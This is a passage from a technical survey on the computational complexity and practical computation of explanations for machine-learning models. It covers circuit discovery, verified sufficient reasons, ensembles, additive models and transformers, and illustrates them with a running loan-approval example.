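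2. Remove the first half. If the output is still right, the change from right to wrong happens later in the order. If it is wrong, the change happens earlier.
3. Keep halving the range until removing the first m neurons leaves the output right but removing the next one as well makes it wrong.
4. Return the circuit without the first m neurons. The next neuron in the order is the breaking point.

For a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs. The result can be very good or very bad, as in the network with 60 features in 30 pairs, which has one hidden neuron per pair and outputs 1 if both features in at least one pair are 1. When every feature is 1, the search removes the first 29 neurons and returns the last one, which is a minimum circuit. When only the first pair is complete, removing the first neuron already makes the output wrong, so the search returns all 30 neurons, including 29 that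 are unnecessary. Testing the neurons one at a time would have taken 30 runs and found the one neuron needed.

The search also works only if the output is wrong once every neuron is removed. The lender's network still approves applicant 1010 with both hidden neurons removed, so that approval has no breaking point.

ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't find the smallest circuit in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain its successes and failures. Removing a quasi-minimal circuit's breaking point has the expected effect, but the circuit may contain many unnecessary parts and may fail on other inputs.

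### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Engineers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, and a tiny change to one of those inputs can break the match. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that a circuit is faithful throughout a continuous region. They offer two guarantees:

- *Input robustness:* the removed parts have fixed values, and the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most δ on every input close to the given ones.
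- *Patching robustness:* on the given inputs, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most δ whatever values the removed parts take, as long as some input in the region produces those values.

To check either guarantee, they join the network and the circuit into one network that computes both outputs, and the verifier bounds the difference between them.

Patching robustness makes a circuit much more like a sufficient reason, with neurons in place of features. For applicant 1110, {h₁} passes the test over all inputs, because h₁ = 1 forces a refusal whatever h₂ is. For applicant 1010, the circuit must keep both neurons, because either one could cause a refusal if its value came from another applicant. The empty circuit, which passed when the neurons outside it were set to zero, now fails.

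Unlike a sufficient reason, a faithful circuit can stop being faithful when something is added to it. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three hidden neurons, a, b and c, which all equal the input x when x is between 0 and 1. The network outputs a − b + c, which is x. If removed neurons are set to zero, removing a or c changes the output to 0, and removing b changes it to 2x, so the deletion algorithm keeps all three. But c alone is enough, because a and b cancel out.

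The guarantee for a circuit therefore depends on the search procedure and on whether faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding parts never destroys it.

| Procedure | Checks for n parts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass of deletion | n | Subset-minimal if faithfulness is monotone |
| Repeated passes until nothing changes | At most n(n + 1)/2 | No single part is superfluous |
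| Smallest hitting sets | Exponentially many in the worst case | Minimum if faithfulness is monotone |

The last procedure uses the same duality as the search for a minimum sufficient reason. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful. A minimum circuit is a smallest set that contains at least one part from every blocking set, so even an incomplete list gives a lower bound on the circuit's size.

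Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotone under three conditions: it includes both guarantees, the region for patching contains the region for inputs, and the parts' values can be mixed freely. The last condition means that if one input produces certain values in some parts and another input produces certain values in others, some single input produces both sets of values. The lender's two neurons satisfy it because they depend on different features. Networks with several hidden layers rarely satisfy it, since the values in one layer determine those in the next.

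They tested the method on four small image networks by running two versions of deletion on each and comparing the circuits found. One version tested a few sample images, and the other proved input robustness at every step. The parts were neurons for MNIST and filters for the others. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image.

| Images | Parts in network | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
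|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second on average. The proved circuits are robust by construction and only slightly larger. Each verifier query had a limit of 45 seconds, and the percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the final check timed out.

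The small difference in circuit size depends on how large the region is. When Hadad and colleagues let each MNIST pixel change five times as much, the proved circuits grew to an average of 29 of the 31 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits was robust. On CIFAR-10, the circuits with proved patching robustness kept 66 of 72 filters and took 90 minutes to compute. Circuits this large are faithful but explain little, because they include nearly the whole network.

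In a separate test on single MNIST images, they looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons. There are at most 4,991 such sets among 31 neurons. In some runs, the resulting lower bound equalled the size of the circuit that deletion had found. Where faithfulness is monotone, this proves that no smaller circuit exists.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A circuit can also change when the engineer picks different examples of the same behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that works with any discovery algorithm. The method runs the algorithm on many random subsets of the examples, leaving out each example with probability p, and counts how often each part appears in the circuit. It keeps a part if the share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold τ, and drops parts for which the result is unclear.

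The guarantee covers up to r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. With r such edits, the random subset leaves out every edited example with probability at least pʳ, in which case the edits make no difference. The share of votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and it stays above one half if pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

With the default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives r = 1. After one edit, the algorithm still selects a part that was in the circuit in a majority of the random subsets, but that share may fall below 95%. For instance, if the algorithm selects a part unless one particular photograph is present, adding that photograph lowers the share from 100% to 60%. With larger sets of examples, Anani and colleagues reach values of r up to 59. Using 1,000 random subsets takes only about 2.4 times as long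 as a single run, because they can reuse most of the work.

Stability is a different property from faithfulness. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the stable circuits used 34% of an image classifier's channels and classified 95% of the images correctly. The ordinary circuits used 70% and got 83% right, compared with 78% for the full network. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the class it was found for, such as crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score. A circuit that is more accurate than its network also fails to reproduce some of the network's mistakes, which are often what an engineer wants to explain. The results for GPT-2 Small are easier to interpret, because the full model was 100% accurate on three language tasks. On those tasks, the stable circuits matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones with 38%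 to 75% fewer connections.

### Several circuits for one network

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

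They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and combines them with AND. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and combines them with OR. An algorithm matches the network if overwriting any of its steps always has the same effect on the output as overwriting the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons. The test therefore can't distinguish between two incompatible accounts of how the network computes XOR.

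The median number of explanations, or interpreted circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were left over for each gate.

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they include circuits that are not subset-minimal, and some of the 85 may differ only by superfluous parts. But removing those parts does not always leave a single circuit, as with applicant 1111, and Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody knows how these numbers change in large language models, where nobody can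 list all the circuits.

If a network has many faithful circuits, a simple heuristic is more likely to find one, but an engineer has less reason to treat that circuit as the explanation.

### Does access to the internals help?

The hardness results for circuits and for sufficient reasons both assume full access to the network, so they differ only in what the explanation claims. They are evidence against the folklore described at the beginning, that full access is a shortcut to understanding a network.

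| Task | Sufficient reason | Local circuit | Global circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one | coNP-complete | One run of the circuit | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether one with at most k members exists | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal one | n calls to a verifier | Open | Open |

Internal explanations are easier to check and somewhat easier to search for when they concern a single input and the removed neurons have fixed values, because such a local circuit applies only to that input. The engineer can confirm with one run that h₁ alone produces the refusal of applicant 1110, but the run gives no information about any other applicant, whereas a sufficient reason covers everyone who shares the listed features.

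The advantage disappears when a circuit has to be faithful on every input. One example is checking a circuit in the network that represents a Boolean formula. The network's last hidden neuron is 1 when the formula is true, and without that neuron the output is always 0. The circuit that leaves out this neuron is therefore faithful on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete.

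In the last row of the table, explanations in terms of features even have an advantage. One pass of deletion is enough to find a sufficient reason, although each step needs a verifier. For a local circuit, each step takes only one run of the network, but the pass may leave superfluous neurons that cancel each other out.

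## What makes one model harder to explain than another?

The usual complexity classes, such as NP and Σ₂ᵖ, do not separate deep networks from shallow ones, despite deep networks' reputation for being harder to explain. Finding the smallest change is already NP-hard with one hidden layer, and Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for networks hold for a small, fixed number of layers. Adding layers cannot move these problems into a higher class, because they are already as hard as they can be for any model that runs in polynomial time.

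### Depth

Barceló and colleagues therefore compared depths using parameterized complexity, with the number k of changed features as the parameter. The problem is still hard with one hidden layer. The network for Vertex Cover has a hidden unit relu(1 − x_u − x_v) for each edge. If each unit instead subtracts all the features in a larger set from 1, the smallest change to the all-zero input is a smallest hitting set, which is W[2]-hard to find. So finding the smallest change is probably not fixed-parameter tractable for any network deeper than a perceptron, and comparing depths can only distinguish degrees of hardness.

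The classes W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy whose levels correspond roughly to the depth of Boolean circuits. Barceló and colleagues use a related hierarchy, W(Maj)[t], whose circuits contain only majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, much as a neuron compares a sum with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues prove that for every t ≥ 1, the smallest-change problem for networks with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7].

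With t = 1, the problem for 6 layers belongs to W(Maj)[10]. With t = 11, the problem for 36 layers is W(Maj)[11]-hard. If every level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one before, the problem is harder for 36 layers than for 6. The proof covers only networks whose weights and biases each have at most logarithmically many digits in the number of neurons, or on the order of 20 binary digits for a million neurons. A majority gate has no weights, but a circuit can imitate a weight by repeating a wire, and short weights keep the number of copies manageable.

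The theorem shows only that the problem for 33 layers is W(Maj)[10]-hard. The problem for 6 layers could be equally hard, so the theorem does not separate 6 layers from 33, let alone 6 from 7. It also does not imply that known algorithms take longer on deeper networks, apart from the time needed to run the networks. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* points out that, for any model that runs in polynomial time, the smallest change can be found by trying every set of at most k features, which takes about nᵏ runs of the model at any depth.

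### Trees and rules

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* also covers models with visible logic and determines which of their properties must be small for explanations to be easy to find. Besides decision trees, it analyses rule sets, which give a default output unless at least one rule applies. The lender's policy is a rule set with two rules and approval as the default. There are 2,304 combinations of model, explanation and parameter, and the main ones are as follows.

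| Model | What is small | Minimum sufficient reason | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The explanation | W[1]-hard | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | The number of leaves with the rarer output | Fixed-parameter tractable | Polynomial time |
| Rule set | The explanation | coNP-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Rule set | The explanation and each rule | coNP-hard | Fixed-parameter tractable |
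| Rule set | The number of rules | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Majority vote of trees | Each tree | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| Majority vote of trees | The number of trees | NP-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Majority vote of trees | The number of trees and each tree | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |

Rule sets are harder to explain than trees, although they look at least as readable. Even checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for a rule set, because it includes deciding whether an OR of ANDs is always true. A tree avoids this difficulty because every input reaches exactly one leaf, while several rules can apply to the same input.

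Short rules do make the smallest change easier to find. To turn a refusal into an approval, an algorithm can pick any rule that applies and try changing the input to break each of its conditions in turn. After each change, it repeats this with another rule that applies. With rules of at most r conditions and at most k changes, there are at most rᵏ cases, or 1,024 for r = 4 and k = 5. For applicant 1111, this produces the four subset-minimal contrastive reasons directly. To turn an approval into a refusal, the algorithm only has to find the rule that needs the fewest changes to apply.

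Several of the positive results in the table follow from one theorem about Boolean circuits. It states that finding minimum sufficient reasons and smallest changes is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the circuit's rank-width, a measure of how tangled its wiring is, and the number of majority gates is constant. The proof expresses "S is a sufficient reason" as a logical sentence of fixed length about sets of gates, which a general-purpose algorithm can evaluate. A decision tree in which the rarer output occurs at m leaves becomes a circuit of rank-width at most 3 · 2ᵐ, because removing m gates leaves wiring without loops. This bound grows exponentially with m, so the theorem is more useful for identifying which structure makes a model easier to explain than for writing fast software.

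### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, often by majority vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that two linear models are enough to make explanation hard. Two thresholds can together require an exact total. Suppose four features have the weights 3, 5, 6 and 9. One model votes 1 if the total is at least 13 and the other votes 1 if it is at most 13, so a majority for 1 requires a total of exactly 13. No combination of these weights adds up to 13, so the output is always 0 and the empty set is a sufficient reason for it.

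For a single perceptron, it takes polynomial time to check a sufficient reason, find a shortest one, or find the smallest change to the input that changes the output. When two linear models are combined, checking a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete and finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete, because it is NP-complete to decide whether some of the weights add up to an exact total. With five linear models, finding a shortest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is for neural networks.

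The first two of these results depend on weights with many digits. Suppose there are 100 features and every weight is a whole number between −127 and 127. Each perceptron's total then lies between −12,700 and 12,700, so there are at most about 645 million pairs of totals that the two perceptrons can reach. An algorithm can list these pairs by going through the features one at a time, then use the list to check a sufficient reason on an ordinary computer.

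The number of models matters more for trees. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations of leaves. An algorithm can check a sufficient reason by searching for a combination that gives the opposite output and whose paths are consistent with one another and with the fixed features. Three trees with 100 leaves each have up to a million combinations, while a hundred trees with three leaves each have up to about 5 × 10⁴⁷, although both ensembles have 300 leaves in total. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally better than many shallow ones.

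For a fixed number of trees, checking a sufficient reason, finding the smallest change and computing Shapley values for independent features all take polynomial time. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for one tree. But an algorithm can extract every subset-minimal contrastive reason from the combinations of leaves, then use a satisfiability solver to find a smallest hitting set.

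Combining small models does not guarantee that the result is easy to explain if there can be many of them. The lender's policy is a majority vote of three small trees. The first votes for refusal if income is low and debt is high, the second if there is a missed payment and no guarantor, and the third always votes for refusal. A longer list of rules needs one small tree per rule and almost as many trees that always vote for refusal. If each rule has three conditions, its tree needs only four leaves, but checking a proposed sufficient reason for the vote is still coNP-complete.

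Combining neural networks changes none of these classes, because one can merge several networks and their vote into a single network in polynomial time.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own component and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if

β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ) ≥ 0.

Each component fᵢ of an additive model takes only one feature as input, but it can be as simple as a smooth curve or as complicated as a neural network. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan et al.) shows that the difficulty of explaining an additive model depends on the values its features can take, which is not the case for decision trees or ordinary neural networks.

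If every feature takes its value from a short, fixed list, an algorithm can run each component on every value of its feature and record the largest drop in the total that changing the feature could cause. It then ranks the features by this drop, as for a perceptron, and uses the ranking to find a shortest sufficient reason or a smallest change. This takes polynomial time even if every component is a large neural network.

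The method becomes impractical if a feature can be any whole number with up to 100 binary digits, because the list then has 2¹⁰⁰ values. The digits of one number can also encode 100 yes/no features, so a component with one input can represent a whole formula. Checking a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete if the components are neural networks or sums of trees. It still takes polynomial time if they are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, because calculus gives the highest and lowest points of each piece. An engineer can often avoid the problem by dividing a feature such as income into a few ranges before training.

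Even in the hard cases, finding a shortest sufficient reason for an additive model takes only a polynomial number of verifier calls. The verifier can find each component's worst value separately, and ranking the features then takes little work. For networks in general, a polynomial number of calls is probably not enough.

Deciding whether a feature ever affects the output can be easier when features are continuous. For example, a perceptron with yes/no features might have the weights 3, 5, 6, 9 and 1 and output 1 if the total is at least 14. The last feature matters only when the others add up to exactly 13, which never happens. Checking whether a feature matters is coNP-complete in general, even with yes/no features. But if the features vary continuously and the components are smooth curves, the total takes every value between its extremes. Any component that is not flat then changes the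 output in some borderline case, as long as the model gives both outputs, so an algorithm only has to check whether the curve is flat.

The advantages of additive models disappear if components can depend on several features at once. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that finding a shortest sufficient reason is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if each component depends on at most a constant number of features. Part of the reason is that a component with three inputs can compute whether one clause of a formula is false, so a threshold on the sum of these components determines whether the whole formula is true.

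The paper gives efficient methods for two cases. In one, few components share features. In the other, the explanation must meet a stricter standard, under which a free feature can take a different value in each component. Suppose x₂ is free and appears in two components. The first gives −2 when x₂ is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and the second gives 3 and −2. The total is 1 for either value, so fixing the other features is sufficient. Under the stricter standard, both components can give −2 at once, for a total of −4, so the same explanation fails. Because the values are independent across components, the worst-case losses add up, and an integer-programming solver can search for the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the sum within bounds. Any set it finds is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, though a smaller one may exist.

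### One output or the whole model

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) find that a global explanation, which has to cover every input, is harder to compute than an explanation of one output for perceptrons, but easier for decision diagrams and neural networks. Their global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output on every input, like the questions a lender has to keep on its application form. They also consider redundant features, which belong to no subset-minimal sufficient reason, and necessary features, which belong to every sufficient reason. A feature is globally redundant or globally necessary if it meets the definition for every input.

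| Question | Scope | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | One output | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| | Whole model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | One output | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| | Whole model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
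| Is this feature redundant? | One output | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| | Whole model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | One output | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| | Whole model | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

The global search is easier for diagrams and networks because there is only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason, as Simas also found for application forms on which every combination of answers can occur. Suppose S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs x and y agree on the features that S and T share. Then some input z agrees with x on S and with y on T. Since S and T each determine the output, z has the same output as both x and y. So x and y have the same output, and the shared features alone are a global sufficient reason. Removing superfluous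 features in any order therefore leads to the same set, which is also the smallest.

An algorithm therefore does not have to choose among many subset-minimal reasons, as it must for a single output. For a network, it needs only one verifier call per feature. For a decision tree, it compares each leaf that outputs 0 with each leaf that outputs 1 and checks whether their paths disagree on some feature in the set. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 250,000 pairs to compare.

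Perceptrons lose their advantage because the ranking that makes them easy to explain uses each feature's actual value, which a global reason doesn't have. In the earlier example, deciding whether a global reason must include the feature with weight 1 means searching for other weights that add up to 13. Adding hidden layers to a perceptron therefore makes it harder to find a sufficient reason for one output, but does not raise the complexity class for the whole model.

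A feature is necessary for one output exactly when changing that feature alone changes the output. If the features are yes/no, one extra run of the network is enough to check this. Checking that a feature is necessary for every input is coNP-complete for neural networks.

A different definition of a global reason changes the ranking again. In *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro use the term for a condition that guarantees a particular output, such as "low income and high debt" for refusal. A condition can also compare features. For example, if the lender approves anyone who has exactly one of the first two problems and exactly one of the last two, then "x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₃ ≠ x₄" guarantees approval.

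Checking such a condition is easy for a perceptron, because features that must be equal act like a single feature with their combined weight. It is coNP-complete for decision diagrams, as it is for networks. A small diagram can represent any AND of clauses in which each variable occurs only once, by testing the clauses one after another. If a formula repeats a variable, one can replace each occurrence with a separate copy and add the condition that the copies are equal. Checking whether this condition guarantees the output 0 then means deciding whether the original formula is unsatisfiable.

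Calautti and colleagues are most interested in sufficient conditions that cannot be made more general without losing the guarantee. Checking whether a condition is this general is Π₂ᵖ-complete for both diagrams and networks, but in coNP for perceptrons. They contrast these results with their earlier work on necessary conditions, which every input with a given output must satisfy. Checking those takes only polynomial time for diagrams, because an algorithm can test each part separately, whereas the parts of a sufficient condition may guarantee the output only in combination.

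### Transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes a text as a sequence of tokens and uses attention to pass information between positions. For texts of a fixed length, checking a sufficient reason, finding a shortest one and finding the smallest change are in the same complexity classes as for plain networks. The hardness results apply to any architecture that can represent ReLU networks, and *Unifying Formal Explanations*, by Bassan and colleagues, states its results for this general class. The upper bounds also hold because they require only that the model runs in polynomial time. The efficient methods for perceptrons and trees rely on the structure of those models, so they do not apply to transformers.

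Explanations become much harder to check when the text can be any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a transformer that classifies texts accepts at least one text. They relate this question to explanation with the example of a spam filter. To confirm that certain words always cause the filter to reject an email, one has to show that it accepts no email of any length containing those words.

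The problem is provably undecidable for a class of transformers that theorists often study, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. These transformers use exact arithmetic and average over the positions with the highest attention score. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of digits grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

The problem is decidable if length is limited. It is NP-complete if the running time may grow polynomially with the limit. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the instance gives the limit as a binary number, because about twenty digits can then specify a million tokens. NEXPTIME is the version of NP in which proofs can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

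Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits per value, and Sälzer and colleagues show that this makes the problem decidable even without a limit on length. But the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard if the transformer can encode positions arbitrarily. NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, which can be proven without an assumption such as P ≠ NP.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention step copies information from exactly one position. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts the problem among the hardest solvable with exponential memory. The proof uses texts that record a long computation and label each memory cell with a binary address. With N-digit addresses, a small transformer can check a computation that uses about 2ᴺ cells. The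 length of the shortest text it accepts can therefore be doubly exponential in N, which is too long to write down as a counterexample.

Deployed language models accept only texts up to a maximum length, so the results for bounded texts describe them better. The unbounded results still show a drawback of the transformer's compactness. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some small transformers, any equivalent recurrent network is at least exponentially larger, and any equivalent finite automaton is at least doubly exponentially larger. A finite automaton lists all its states, so an algorithm can quickly determine whether it accepts any text at all, but for those transformers the automaton would be too large to build.

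## What can be computed for real networks today?

Current programs can prove that a set of pixels is a sufficient reason for the output of some small trained image classifiers, though the proofs usually cover only slight changes to the other pixels. A verifier produces each proof, so the speed of verifiers largely determines which networks these programs can explain.

### How a verifier proves a reason

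An engineer can check whether S is a sufficient reason by turning the question into one logical formula, as Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) do in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. The formula combines the network's equations, the allowed values of each feature (with the features in S fixed) and the requirement that some other class score higher. S is a sufficient reason exactly when no input satisfies the formula.

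An exact verifier splits the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. Each case is easy because the network is then linear. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, but the verifier can often skip most of them. Some ReLUs keep the same state for all allowed inputs, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them. If two ReLU states can't occur together, it can discard every case that includes both.

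Bound propagation, a faster method, computes a range of possible values for every neuron in a single pass. Suppose the features in the four-input network can take any value between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks {1, 2} for applicant 1111. With x₁ and x₂ fixed at 1, h₁ is exactly 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so the final sum, h₁ + h₂ − 1, is at least 0. This proves that the lender always refuses.

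The ranges can be too wide when one input affects several neurons. Suppose two neurons both compute relu(x) for an x between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the computed range for the difference is −1 to 1. With this range, the verifier can't prove that the difference stays below ¼, so it returns "unknown".

Better methods bound each neuron by two linear functions of the input. In this example, relu(x) is at least x/2 and at most (x + 1)/2, so the difference is at most ½, which is a tighter bound but still leaves the answer "unknown". Considering each state of the ReLUs separately gives the proof, because the difference is x − x when x is positive and 0 − 0 when x is negative. α,β-CROWN, which *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* describes as the state of the art, combines linear bounds with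 this kind of case splitting.

Even an exact verifier is a complicated program that may contain errors, so some verifiers output a proof that a simpler program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) extends this approach to verifiers that simplify the network first.

### Hundreds of calls and a small radius

The deletion algorithm tests one feature at a time, so a 28-by-28 image can take 784 verifier calls. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the algorithm took an average of 208 seconds per image, or about a quarter of a second per call, for a network that recognises handwritten digits. For a traffic-sign network with 1,024-pixel images, it took six and a half hours per image.

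The calls are this fast only because each free pixel can change by at most a small amount, called the radius. With a small radius, fewer ReLUs can switch state and linear bounds are tighter. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the radius was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between two levels, and the proof for a CIFAR-10 photograph covers no other image that such a file could store.

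A small radius makes the claim much weaker, because the proof does not rule out that a larger change to the free pixels would alter the output. If no change within the radius alters the output, the empty set is a sufficient reason, so the method identifies no pixels for the images that the network classifies most reliably. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) leaves such images out of its averages.

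The radius also affects the length of the reason. In a test on images of digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the average reason grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 pixels at 0.012, while the time to compute it roughly doubled. The length also depended on the order in which the algorithm tested the pixels. At a radius of 0.01, reasons averaged 153 pixels when it started with those to which the output was least sensitive, and 231 when it went through the image in order.

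### Explaining a smaller network first

When Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva introduced abductive explanations for neural networks, they used general-purpose solvers and let free features take any value. This was practical only for small networks. The 2023 tool VeriX used a specialised verifier, let free features vary only within a small radius, and ordered features by sensitivity. It still took 8,815 seconds (nearly two and a half hours) to explain one output of a network that guides aircraft on the ground.

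Its successor, VeriX+, saves verifier calls by testing pixels in batches. If it can free a whole batch, one call replaces many. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries again. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also reuses work from earlier calls. When a batch fails, the next call frees only part of it and so covers a smaller region, where any combination of ReLU states the verifier has already ruled out is still impossible.

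*Explaining, Fast and Slow* makes the calls themselves faster by using a smaller network. In each layer, the method replaces neurons that behave similarly on all allowed inputs with ranges. For example, if a neuron's value is always between 0.9 and 1 and the next layer multiplies it by 2, the method deletes the neuron and adds the range 1.8 to 2 to the next layer's bias. The smaller network's outputs are also ranges, which always contain the original network's outputs.

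Suppose the whole range for the predicted class is above the ranges for all other classes. The original network must then predict the same class on every allowed input, so a sufficient reason for the smaller network is also one for the original. The converse can fail, because the ranges may overlap only as a result of the merging. The algorithm therefore handles each feature as follows:

1. Reduce the network to 10% of its neurons, and use a verifier to check whether the reason is still sufficient without this feature.
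2. If it is, remove the feature from the reason.
3. If it isn't, run the original network on the verifier's counterexample. If the original output changes too, keep the feature.
4. If the original output doesn't change, restore another 10% of the neurons and check again, up to the full network.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example, a network with three features that predicts class 2.

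| Network | Features fixed | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Sufficiency proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| Three neurons merged | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| Three neurons merged | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
| Two neurons merged | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

The smallest network is enough to free feature 1. Freeing feature 2 as well requires a slightly larger one.

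If every check reaches an answer, the algorithm returns the same subset-minimal reason as ordinary deletion in the same order. The table below compares the two methods on three networks. The weight counts are calculated from the published layer sizes, and the reasons were found within 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Images | Weights | Seconds, full network | Seconds, with merging | Pixels in reason, full network | Pixels in reason, with merging |
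|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 400,000 | 208 | 122 | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| Traffic signs | 600,000 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

Merging saves between a third and just over half of the time, which is useful but not enough to make a network ten times as large practical to explain. On the aircraft network, the method took 36 seconds, compared with the 8,815 seconds reported for VeriX. That comparison is less reliable because Bassan and colleagues took the VeriX figure from the earlier paper instead of running both methods under the same conditions.

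### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing pixels one after another makes poor use of graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. But features that each pass the test alone may not be safe to free together. For applicant 1111, the lender still refuses if only the low income or only the missed payment changes, but approves if both change.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, uses linear bounds to free many pixels at once. For each rival class, the bounds give a limit on how far the predicted class's lead can safely fall and the most that each free pixel could lower it. These reductions add up, as they do for a perceptron, so it is safe to free any set of pixels whose total reduction stays within the limit for every rival class.

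For instance, suppose the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20. Freeing the first pixel uses 2 and 8 of them, the second 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. The algorithm frees the third pixel first because it uses at most 30% of either budget, compared with 40% for the first and 70% for the second. Freeing the first pixel too brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing the second as well would bring them to 12 and 15, exceeding the budget of 10, so the second pixel stays in the reason. The algorithm then recomputes the bounds for a region in which only a limited number of the remaining pixels can change at once, and repeats the process.

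On one traffic-sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds to find reasons that averaged 322 features, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and its reasons averaged 338. On another, FAME was about ten times faster, but its reasons were slightly longer, with 333 features instead of 313.

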